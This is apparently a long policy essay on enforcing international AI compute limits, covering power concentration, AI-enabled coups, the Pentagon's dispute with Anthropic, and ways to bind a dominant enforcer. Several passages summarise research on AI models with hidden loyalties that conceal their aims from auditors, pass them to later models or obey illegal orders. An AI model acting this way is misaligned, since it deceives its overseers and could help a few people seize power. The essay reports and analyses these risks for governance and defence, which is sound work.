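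Secrecy creates a further danger. Mueller notes that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations are hard to deter by threatening retaliation, because a state can carry them out without revealing itself. If a data centre failed at a tense moment, its owner might blame the wrong country or mistake an accident for an attack. The new incident channel between Washington and Beijing might help if each side believed the other.

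*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in a newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, opposes enforcing controls on AI through threats of attack between great powers, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience. Their strategy is to make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it.

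In the worked example, resilience would keep a state's chance of winning from falling quickly when its rival's AI improved, so the state would have less reason to attack. A rival of the enforcer could do the same by protecting its submarines and command systems. An enforcer that wanted to avoid war would have reason to allow this, although it would make the limits harder to enforce by force.

### What would settle the question

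Better evidence about Iran would show what preventive strikes can achieve. If inspectors regain full access, they could account for Iran's uranium and work out how quickly the country rebuilt between the two campaigns. If the 2025 strikes delayed a bomb by two years or more, supporters of attacking violators would have a stronger case. If the delay was only a few months, a state enforcing AI limits should expect to need repeated attacks, unless it could also stop the target from replacing its chips.

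Fearon's claim about nuclear weapons is partly testable. Navies could run exercises to measure how reliably the best AI systems find submarines and whether cheap decoys defeat them. If detection improved greatly despite decoys, a rival could reasonably fear losing its deterrent. The results would probably be secret, so outsiders might have to judge by whether nuclear powers changed how they move or hide their weapons.

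Chinese officials' behaviour would be the best guide to whether China might attack an enforcer. If American AI progress led China to put more nuclear weapons on alert, or if Chinese military manuals began to list foreign data centres as targets, that would suggest Burdette and Demelash's estimate was too low. If China instead spent its money on protecting its submarines and building more chips, that would suggest it expected to remain safe while behind.

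Researchers could also run war games with retired officials from both countries. The games could hold the size of the enforcer's lead constant while varying how quickly the lead grew and whether the enforcer obeyed its own cap. If players attacked more often when the lead grew suddenly, the commitment problem would be a good explanation of the danger. If they attacked mainly because they misread an accident or a secret project, better communication would do more to prevent war than a slower timetable.

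## How policing global AI concentrates power inside the enforcing state

An enforcer that overcame resistance abroad would also gain power over its own citizens. Because the United States has most of the world's AI computing power, an American agency that policed every large data centre would spend much of its time on American ones. The government could avoid this by exempting the whole country, or it could hold American companies to the limits and exempt only a project of its own. Security officials might well prefer the second option, since one guarded project is harder to steal from than several companies, but it would put the world's only frontier AI under the control of a handful of people.

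### From inspection to control

The agency would begin with a register of large computers. If it used the 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues propose, the register would cover the leading AI companies and many universities, banks and research hospitals. Inspectors would know who owned the chips and whether the chips were being used to train models or run them. To find hidden clusters, the agency would also collect electricity records, customs declarations and the whereabouts of AI researchers.

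Many of the records that would help an official find a secret data centre would also help one find the president's opponents. The register would show how much compute a newspaper owner or an opposition donor controlled, and when either began a large project. Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the American government can already buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. An enforcement agency would have a respectable reason to buy many more of these records.

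Licensing would let officials use that knowledge to control companies. If nobody may start a large training run without approval, officials can decide which companies grow, usually by delaying licences rather than refusing them. If a company's effective compute would otherwise grow 15-fold a year, a six-month delay would put it almost fourfold behind a favoured rival. The company would have trouble proving that politics caused the delay.

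American presidents have used licences as leverage over companies. In September 1972 Richard Nixon told aides that the *Washington Post*, which was investigating the Watergate burglary, would have trouble renewing the licences of its television stations. Within months several of his supporters had challenged two of the licences. The *Post* kept both, but it spent heavily on lawyers and its share price fell. In August 2025 the chip companies Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from some sales to China in return for export licences. An agency that licensed every large training run could also ask AI developers for money, or for chatbot answers that favour the president.

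Much of this work would be secret, because it would rely on spies and on technical details that could help someone build a dangerous model. Secrecy makes it hard for courts to intervene. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law, five to four, because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their communications. That June a leak revealed that the government had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, with the approval of a court that met in secret. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law the government had relied on to collect the records did not authorise this.

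Secrecy can also keep legislators from overseeing a project. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman led a committee investigating waste in war spending. The secretary of war persuaded him to stop asking about the plants making material for the atomic bomb, and Truman got a full explanation only after he became president.

The government has had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for eighty years without any president becoming a dictator, which is evidence that an AI project exempt from the global limits need not produce one. But a nuclear bomb is of little use against a newspaper or a rival candidate. AI could search records, write propaganda and break into an opponent's computers, so Katzke and Futerman expect a state superintelligence project to give its controllers unprecedented power at home. An AI project whose systems did most of the research could also need far fewer people than the Manhattan Project,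 which employed about 130,000 at its peak, so fewer people would be in a position to object.

### How a few people could take over a country

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed account of this danger. It considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. It estimates that if such systems needed no more computation than a human brain, the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion of them by 2030. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. Many would not start out intending a coup, and might only want somewhat more power.

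Such a person would have three new advantages. One is a workforce that doesn't refuse orders. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, some of whom refuse. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him, and the attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead. The third in line carried out the order, but the resignations turned much of the country against Nixon. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Parliament voted that night to end martial law, and some commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag legislators out.

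An illegal order is more likely to stay secret when fewer people are needed to carry it out. If an order needs the help of 50 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 8%. If AI replaces all but five of them, that chance rises to 77%.

AI systems need not be obedient in this way. Davidson and colleagues expect considerable pressure for military AI to follow the law, but they think a crisis could weaken it. In one of their scenarios, officials hurriedly buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. Even careful developers would struggle to say what a system should do in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court disagree about what the law is.

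Hidden loyalties are another advantage, since an AI system could appear to serve the army while secretly working for the head of the company that built it. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims until a chosen moment, but the deception is crude, and hiding it in a leading product would currently take many engineers. Once AI did the engineering, a chief executive could have a hidden loyalty built in without telling anyone. Each generation of systems could then build the same loyalty into the next, eventually including systems used by armed forces.

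The plotter might also have exclusive access to the best AI. Rising costs are pushing smaller developers out, and faster research could let the leading developer pull further ahead. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. The heads of the winning project could demand sole access to the unrestricted version of each model, citing security or productivity, and replace the employees who used to have it.

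These advantages reinforce each other. A project leader whose AI staff obey only him could have them build secret loyalties into the army's drones and advise him on how to avoid discovery. This requires AI much more capable than any that existed when the paper appeared in April 2025.

### Which dangers enforcement would make worse

How enforcement affects these dangers depends on whether it also binds the enforcing government. The table is an inference from the paper, which doesn't discuss global limits.

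| Danger | Limits with an exempt state project | Limits that also bind the government | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive access | Much worse, because the project's competitors have to stop | Much smaller, because nobody has the strongest systems | Depends on whether one company pulls ahead |
| Hidden loyalties | Harder to find, because no outsider has comparable expertise | Less likely, because AI stays too weak to hide them well | Company leaders could insert them, but rival companies could help find them |
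| AI that replaces staff who might refuse | About the same, unless enforcement leads to an arms race | Somewhat smaller, because weaker systems can replace fewer people | Grows as companies, armies and governments automate |

Enforcement does the most damage by leaving the enforcing government with exclusive access to frontier AI. An American company that had to stop training would fall behind its own government's project as quickly as a Chinese company would. The American company could then no longer offer a court, a newspaper or an opposition party a system comparable to the president's.

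Davidson and colleagues also argue that a single project would be far better than anyone else at inserting and detecting hidden loyalties in AI systems, so outsiders could not check its work, and its own AI auditors might share the loyalty they were looking for. The armed forces would also depend on one supplier for everything. If several companies had similar abilities, the armed forces could use one company's systems to watch another's.

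A government could replace soldiers and officials with AI whether or not global limits existed. But armies automate faster when they fear a rival's attack, so an enforcer that provoked its rivals might deploy robots before testing them properly.

If the limits also bound the government, the strongest systems would not exist and most of the paper's argument would no longer apply. The register and the licences would still be dangerous, because an official can abuse both using the AI available in 2026.

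Without enforcement, company leaders could hold the strongest systems and keep secret what those systems can do. Davidson and colleagues think the head of a leading AI project is the person most likely to plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system, and when their paper appeared, no law required American companies to disclose what their internal models could do. Inspectors who knew what every large cluster was doing would make this much harder. Some domestic policing therefore probably reduces the risk of a company takeover, even as it increases the risk of a government takeover.

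A government can restrain a company as long as the company's AI does not give it a decisive advantage. If the government has no frontier project of its own, a president who wants to misuse AI needs a supplier's help. In 2026 one supplier refused some of what the American government asked for.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The main record of this dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, used the models, and had no technical way to enforce these terms.

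In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. The company kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance but gave up most of the others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets by themselves, and that much AI surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the demand a "simple, commonsense request" and said no company would dictate how the Pentagon made operational decisions, according to Common Dreams.

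On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

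On 27 February President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products, allowing up to six months for those that needed to switch. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Several agencies cut off Claude that day. The memorandum justifying the designation was four pages long. Its author dated it 2 March, three days after both announcements, and wrote to Amodei on 4 March that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

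Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect.

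On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law at issue in California covers sabotage by an "adversary", while this one covers "any person". The appeals court thought that Anthropic's training of the model could constrain military operations even if the company could not change it afterwards. It found that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures but that this made no difference. It also found that the order was a response to a contract dispute, not to Anthropic's opinions.

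The judges disagreed about the significance of a version of Claude refusing some requests from the government's disease control agency in 2025. Judge Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The appeals court counted the refusals as evidence that Claude might fail in battle. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider on 13 October, and the case was still open in November.

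The dispute was about a contract, and the government did not try to limit anyone's AI development. The court's account does not show that the Pentagon used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or had decided to. It does show how fast federal agencies will act on a president's social media post, before lawyers have written a justification. Employees at these agencies did not refuse the order, although many may have had no reason to think it illegal.

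The dispute also shows that one company's refusal can achieve little. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. If five companies could each supply a system and each had an independent 50% chance of refusing a particular use, all five would refuse only about 3% of the time. Competition protects the army from depending on one supplier's hidden loyalties, but it makes it easy to replace a supplier that refuses. An exempt state project would have no outside supplier that could refuse.

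Supporters of the Pentagon argue that an elected government, not a company, should decide which lawful uses of AI are acceptable. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that companies may criticise the government and refuse its business, and that judges may review its security claims. He objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders could not be sure what it would allow. This is a reasonable objection to relying on companies to restrain the state, but a weaker answer to Amodei's complaint that the law on surveillance had gaps Congress had not filled.

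The appeals court's reading of the law may turn a power associated with hostile suppliers into one the government can use against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026). An executive with the power to license AI models would not need that law, since it could withhold approval for a company's next model. In June, a different department switched off two of Anthropic's models with an order under export control law, so officials already have several ways to put pressure on an AI company.

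### If China were the enforcer

The Chinese Communist Party already has most of the powers that enforcement would give an American president, so a compute register and a licensing system would add little to its power. The army answers to the Party, courts do not overrule its leaders, and a 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to assist with intelligence work. Companies must register public chatbots and pass a security assessment before launching them. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech.

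Chinese leaders still depend on other people, though. In October 1976, a month after Mao's death, senior officials arrested his widow and three of her allies with the help of the leadership's own guards. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing and went to prison for it. Other commanders obeyed and the killings went ahead, but any leader planning such an order has to consider that many officers might refuse. Soldiers and guards that could not refuse orders would remove one of the few remaining checks on a Chinese leader.

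Enforcing the limits would change less inside China than inside the United States, because Chinese citizens have less freedom to lose. But the loss might be harder to reverse, since they could not vote out whoever controlled the exempt project. Foreigners would also be subject to a government that its own citizens cannot remove. The United States has more people and institutions that could prevent a loss of freedom, but that advantage depends on how well they would resist a president set on using the powers of enforcement at home.

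### Safeguards against a determined executive

Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose, but they still expect the safeguards to help, partly because many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Safeguards that stop those leaders may not stop a president who has already decided to seize power, so each one needs to be tested against that case.

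Several agencies could each hold one of the keys needed to train or use a frontier model, but this works only if they can refuse. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. Eight months later a judge ruled that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate them. A president who can replace the people holding the keys effectively controls every key, so at least one should belong to someone the president cannot dismiss, such as a judge, an official chosen by Congress or an allied government. Keys also stop protecting a model once someone has unlocked it and copied the weights. Chips that need new permission every week, as Buterin suggests, would avoid that problem, provided the project used no other chips.

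**Access for Congress and the courts.** A 1946 US law put the atomic energy programme under a civilian commission and required the commission to keep a joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed". A similar committee for AI would be much harder to mislead if it had its own technical staff and could test the models itself.

A determined president could withhold information, and committee members from his own party might let him. Congress's control of the budget may be a stronger protection. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency and moved about $6 billion of military money to a border wall that Congress had declined to fund in full. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that a frontier cluster for 2028 would cost more than three times as much, an amount much harder to divert unnoticed. But a government could avoid that expense by seizing a company's cluster.

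Courts could require warrants for inspections. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in, but it makes exceptions for closely regulated industries, and a law licensing all large data centres might well create another. The Anthropic case also suggests that courts may act slowly and defer to the government. The final ruling in California came six months after Trump's post. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had to win only once to create risks for everyone using Anthropic's models. An enforcement agency that could rely on several overlapping laws would have the same advantage.

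**Audits for hidden loyalties.** Auditors would look for aims that a model conceals. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked separate teams to find it. Teams that could study the training data succeeded, but a team that could only question the model failed. Auditors would therefore need the project's data, its code and records of who changed what, and they would have to repeat the work for each new model. The president could refuse them access on security grounds. The armed forces could refuse any system that had not been audited, which would give generals a reason to insist on access, but the president could replace those generals. If he openly ordered developers to build systems that obeyed him above all, auditors could report this but not prevent it.

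Published rules of use could require government AI to follow the law, not to serve a party's interests and to refuse to help anyone tamper with later models. Developers could train systems to follow these rules, and the public would know what counted as a breach. Davidson and colleagues were especially hopeful about supply contracts, because a government cannot change a company's terms by itself. The Pentagon got around this by blacklisting the company that refused to change its terms.

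The effect of a rule that AI must follow the law also depends on who interprets the law. In August 2002, Justice Department lawyers secretly advised that most harsh interrogation methods were not torture, and the department withdrew the opinion only after it leaked in 2004. A president could get similar advice about surveillance, and an AI system trained to defer to government lawyers would accept it. Rules that name forbidden acts, such as detaining legislators or monitoring journalists, leave lawyers less room to give such advice.

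All four safeguards mainly help to slow a president down and expose what he is doing, so they rely on other people being able to act on what they learn. Having no exempt state project would be a more direct protection. Davidson and colleagues advise against centralising AI development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. If it is, they would let several companies adapt and sell the project's models and require the legislature to approve senior appointments. This would leave more sites to guard and more chances for a model to leak, and competition could make it harder to develop AI carefully.

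### What would settle the question

The full appeals court in Washington could soon provide some evidence of whether American courts can hold an executive to its own rules even on AI and national security. A ruling that the Pentagon had to follow the required procedures before designating Anthropic would suggest that they can. If the court lets the designation stand, an enforcement agency could expect similar deference.

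Researchers could test for favouritism in the Commerce Department's export licensing by checking whether companies that publicly criticise the president wait longer for licences than those that support him, allowing for the type of chip and the destination. Congress would probably have to demand the data, since the department does not publish individual decisions.

Experiments could test how well audits detect hidden loyalties in AI models. One team could plant loyalties in some models and leave others alone, while other teams tried to tell them apart using AI six or twelve months older than the models. If the auditors found nearly all the planted loyalties, a single state project would be less dangerous than Davidson and colleagues fear. If they did little better than guessing, nobody outside such a project could vouch that its models had no hidden loyalties.

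Armies could also test whether replacing soldiers with AI removes the check that soldiers provide when they refuse orders. In simulations, officers and AI systems could receive the same orders, some illegal and some only doubtful, without being told which were which. Replacing soldiers would threaten democracy less if the AI systems refused illegal orders at least as often as the officers did, even after someone had tried to retrain them to obey. But if a few hours of retraining made them obey, whoever controlled the retraining could make the army carry out illegal orders.

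## Whether a dominant enforcer can be bound by rules

Foreign governments could restrain an enforcer in a way that its own officials often cannot, because a president cannot dismiss a foreign government. But if other states can overrule the enforcer, a violator's friends can use that power to protect the violator, and without it other states have little reason to trust the enforcer.

The severity of this dilemma depends partly on how well other states judge the enforcer's proposed actions. Suppose every approving state must agree before the enforcer acts, and each independently rejects 10% of justified actions and 70% of abusive ones. With one approving state, 90% of justified actions and 30% of abusive ones go ahead. With three, 73% of justified actions and about 3% of abusive ones do. These invented numbers suggest that a few vetoes do more good than harm, provided that the states holding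 them are impartial. An ally of the accused state might reject every action against it. The enforcer also has to obey the vetoes, which is harder to arrange.

### Why strong states sometimes limit themselves

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, explains why a dominant state might accept limits. He studies the settlements that followed major wars, when the winner suddenly had far more power than any other state. A winner can dominate the others, withdraw, or build a lasting order that they willingly support. To build that order, it has to convince weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. It does so by joining institutions that restrict how it uses its power, which Ikenberry calls strategic restraint. In return, the weaker states commit themselves to rules that suit the leader and may outlast its advantage.

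His main example is the United States, which between 1944 and 1951 helped create the United Nations, the Bretton Woods economic institutions, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. He thinks these arrangements help explain why Western Europe and Japan did not turn against the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. He also expects a very large gap in power to make such bargains easier, because the leader can do without short-term gains and the weaker states have more to fear without a bargain. He thinks democracies can make more convincing commitments.

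However, Ikenberry acknowledges that the United States tried to tie other states down while leaving itself as free as possible. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubts that such institutions effectively limit a hegemon's power. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003, without the Security Council's approval, supports his doubt. Ikenberry (2019), in *Reflections on After Victory*, re-examined his argument in light of events including the invasion.

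The bargain is also less attractive to a state that expects to grow stronger. Suppose a leading state could take 70 out of every 100 now without rules, or 60 both now and later under lasting rules. If it expects its share without rules to fall to 40 later, it would get 120 over the two periods by accepting the rules and 110 by refusing them. If it expects AI to raise that share to 95, it would get 165 by refusing, so it has no reason to sign.

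Weaker states have the opposite incentives: they would rather wait if they expect the leader to decline, and sign early if they expect it to pull away. A bargain is most likely while neither side is sure who will gain, or while the leader still needs something it cannot easily make or seize, such as Dutch lithography machines. Fear of a preventive attack could also persuade a rising leader to accept limits. All these reasons to bargain weaken as the leader approaches a decisive strategic advantage, so any binding rules would have to be agreed early.

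### Weighted votes

Other states have had a vote on how the United States used a strategic technology. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communication satellites. The United States had the technology and money to build the network alone, but in 1964 it formed Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it needed other countries to accept ground stations and reserve radio frequencies.

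Intelsat gave its members votes based on how much they were likely to use the system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, so some European countries had to agree. If members were deadlocked after 60 days, some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, needed only 8.5 extra points. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that many, so the Europeans could delay the United States on those decisions but not stop it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

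These rules often prevented the United States from acting alone, but they gave other members no way to act against it. An AI enforcer would need a different rule, because other states might have to vote to punish it. Suppose the leader holds 45% of the votes and the other states together hold 55%.

| Votes needed to act | Can the leader act alone? | Can the leader block everyone else? |
|---|---|---|
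| 40% | Yes | No |
| 52% | No | No |
| 60% | No | Yes |

If the leader holds 45% of the votes and punishment requires 60%, the leader needs another 15 points to punish anyone, but the other states can't punish the leader because they hold only 55%. With a 52% threshold, they can punish it only if they are almost unanimous. Any group of states holding more than three points could block the punishment, so the leader might need to win over only one friendly government.

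If a leader holds a share *s* of the votes, the threshold for passing a decision must be above *s* to prevent the leader from acting alone, and no higher than 100% − *s* to prevent the leader from blocking the others. No threshold meets both conditions if *s* is 50% or more, so a leader with at least half the votes can always act alone, block everyone else, or both.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes an organisation, modelled on Intelsat, that would build AGI and forbid members from training other models above 10^27 FLOP without its approval. The United States would hold 52% of the shares. Major decisions, including enforcement, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the nine founding countries. The United States could not take a major decision alone, but it could block enforcement against itself.

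The United States might also end up with a larger share of the votes than its 52% of the shares suggests. Investors could buy up to 23% of the shares, but companies and individuals would not get votes. If they bought the whole 23% and the organisation counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 67.5% of the votes (52 out of 77). Only the rule about founding countries would then prevent it from deciding everything alone.

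A simple improvement would be to bar a state from voting on whether it has broken the rules. In the 45% example, a ruling against the leader would then need about 37 points, two thirds of the remaining votes, and the leader could no longer protect itself with just one ally. It could still ignore the ruling, so voting works best when the other states control something the leader needs and can withhold it if the leader disobeys.

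### Reciprocal steps and inspection of the enforcer

The Baruch Plan would have left the Soviet Union exposed until the United States chose to give up its bombs. States can reduce this risk by dividing a large concession into small ones and checking each before making the next. In the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear weapons in three phases over seven years and to inspect each other along the way.

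An AI enforcer could open a few of its data centres to inspection each time other states opened some of theirs, and leave its defence laboratories until later. If it stopped cooperating, the other states would have lost only what they gave up in the latest step. Regular inspections would also make it harder for the enforcer to secretly exempt itself from the limits.

Small steps can still fail near the end. Suppose there are ten steps, each worth 3 to a state if both sides complete it, and a state can gain 10 by cheating on any one of them, which ends the process. Cooperation is worth 30 at the start but only 9 when three steps are left, so a state then gains more by cheating. A state that expects the other to cheat at the eighth step has reason to cheat at the seventh, and so on back to the first. The process holds if completing it brings a continuing benefit worth more than 7, such as access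 to shared AI models, that a state would lose by cheating.

Inspectors would also have more to check in the enforcer's country than in most others. Patell and Guest note that a rival would need to know that the powerful systems it can see are safe and that no others are hidden. Ruling out hidden systems would require tracking large amounts of compute throughout the United States. Inspectors would also have to check each model more than once, since anyone with its weights can cheaply undo the training that made it refuse certain requests. American companies would resist inspections that might reveal how to build better models.

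This device suits two strong rivals better than a dominant enforcer and many weak states. A rival can answer a missed step by expanding its own AI programme, whereas a weak state that refuses to let inspectors in faces the enforcer's penalties.

### Mandates that expire

Other states could give the enforcer its powers for a fixed period, after which it would need their consent to continue. Intelsat shows that this can work. The first agreements were temporary, and the other members accepted American control partly because they had been promised new negotiations, which began in 1969. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, the American share of votes was capped at 40%, and the American company that had managed the system lost that role.

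American negotiators had foreseen this and tried to make the temporary period last as long as possible. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, so delay strengthened Europe's position. Forethought warns that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance in AI grows. Renewal talks might then give the enforcer more power instead of less.

The length of the term therefore matters. If limits stopped everyone else while the enforcer's effective compute grew 15-fold a year, its lead would almost double every three months. Forethought's proposed AGI organisation would replace its temporary rules within five years of building AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. Five years could be long enough for the leader to make negotiations over the new rules meaningless, but a three-month mandate would leave inspectors and companies unsure whether the rules would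 survive. Another Forethought proposal would tie negotiations to AI's abilities instead of dates. When AI reached an agreed threshold, the United States would pause frontier development for a month while governments drafted treaties.

States must also decide whether the limits expire with the enforcer's mandate. If they do, governments that fear an unrestrained AI race may renew the mandate even if they distrust the enforcer. It would be better to keep the limits and end only the enforcer's special powers, though someone else would then have to enforce them.

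Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement included a rule that could help bind a dominant enforcer. Any party could report a serious violation to the Security Council, and United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to continue suspending them. A veto could not block the sanctions, because vetoing that resolution would bring them back. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that an automatic penalty still needs states to carry it out.

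The same idea could apply to an AI enforcer. Its right to buy lithography machines or memory chips could end each year unless the countries supplying them voted to renew it. This would give the expiry date some force, at least until the enforcer could make these products itself.

### Chips that also limit the enforcer

Hardware could hold the enforcer to a cap without relying on its promises. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses adding a small processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip has done and enforce agreed rules about what it may do.

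One application is what Patell and Guest call balance-of-power guarantees, which could preserve an international balance even if one country would otherwise make much faster progress in AI than its rivals. For example, every chip could carry the same limit on training, so that the enforcer could not freeze foreign projects while continuing its own.

The enforcer would be the state most likely to build a secret way around the rules, since it might also design the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each make a version of the added processor. Every instruction would go through both processors, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc would have to trust only its own processor, and other countries could trust the chip as long as the blocs did not collude. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, using two processors raises the expense from 5% to 10% of a chip's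 cost.

Inspectors from both blocs would also watch production and test random samples. If they thoroughly examined one chip in 1,000, there would be a 37% chance that they tested none of a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. A cluster of that many chips could far exceed the training cap that Scher and colleagues propose, so sampling alone is not enough. Aarne and Petrie therefore want several independent checks, including records of where chips go and searches by intelligence agencies. Even one compromised chip might let someone copy a powerful model out of the system.

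Older chips are a bigger problem for binding the United States, which has most of them. If the world's stock of computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips made before the new rules would make up 16% of the total after two years and about 6% after three, which is still far more than a large training run needs. States would have to register, monitor or destroy the old chips. Patell and Guest also cite an estimate that the new technology might take several years to develop.

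Someone must also be able to change the rules on the chips. If every major state has to agree, any one of them can block an urgent update. Aarne and Petrie consider a basic set of rules that would still apply when states disagree. This would protect everyone from a sudden change by the enforcer, but an outdated cap might allow dangerous models as training methods improve.

The AGI organisation that Forethought describes would also have physical restraints that make it harder for the United States to seize the project. Only half of its compute would be in the United States, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have switches that could shut down its data centres. Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two thirds of the countries would have to agree before anyone could use the model.

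The switches raise the original dilemma again. If each of the nine countries had an independent 2% chance a year of using its switch by mistake or for private advantage, the project would face about a 17% chance of an unjustified shutdown each year. Requiring three countries to act together would reduce that risk but give the United States more chances to talk a country out of a justified shutdown.

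### Visible restraint

The enforcer could also try to convince other states that it would not use its advantage to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. Penalties that matter to the United States today might seem trivial after AI has made it much richer and stronger. Even if its current leaders are sincere, they may change their minds or leave office.

Spending money to show good intentions would not solve this. A government planning to dominate others later would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack, so it would be just as willing to pay. A useful penalty has to fall only on a government that breaks its promise, and has to be larger than what that government would gain by breaking it.

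Some options would use existing institutions. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, an attack designed to prevent effective retaliation. Patell and Guest warn that such a requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week, but an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end much sooner. Congress could also tighten the rules that let presidents hide secret operations from most of its members. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, although nobody can yet make models follow such instructions reliably.

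A more speculative option is for the United States to put some of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could destroy them if the United States attacked someone. This would work better than depositing money, because $1 trillion is about 3% of America's yearly output now but would be 0.3% if AI made the economy ten times larger. The United States might still try to seize the chips, but it would have to do so while attacking its victim.

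The United States could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or connect important military data centres to a system that would cut their power if the United States struck first. Both designs require a machine to determine who attacked first. An opponent might trick such a system into disabling American defences, and other states would want proof that the United States had no weapons elsewhere without these restrictions.

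Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept the most demanding measures today. They also note that new rules about AI weapons could alarm other countries by suggesting that such weapons are close. Weaker measures might still reassure an uncertain rival. But restraint of this kind leaves the enforcer with its superior AI, so it does much more to reduce the danger of war than to correct an unequal rule.

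### Two enforcers or many

If the United States and China enforced the limits together, each would have the means to inspect the other and a strong reason to do it well. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on this. But the two states, which have most of the world's AI computing power, could agree to treat everyone else badly.

Suppose the United States and China each have 35% of the votes and all other states together have 30%. With a 60% threshold, any two of these three groups can outvote the third. The other states could join either large power to punish its rival, but the two large powers could also act together to impose whatever they liked. With a 75% threshold, the two powers would need some support from the other states, but either power could block any action, including one against itself.

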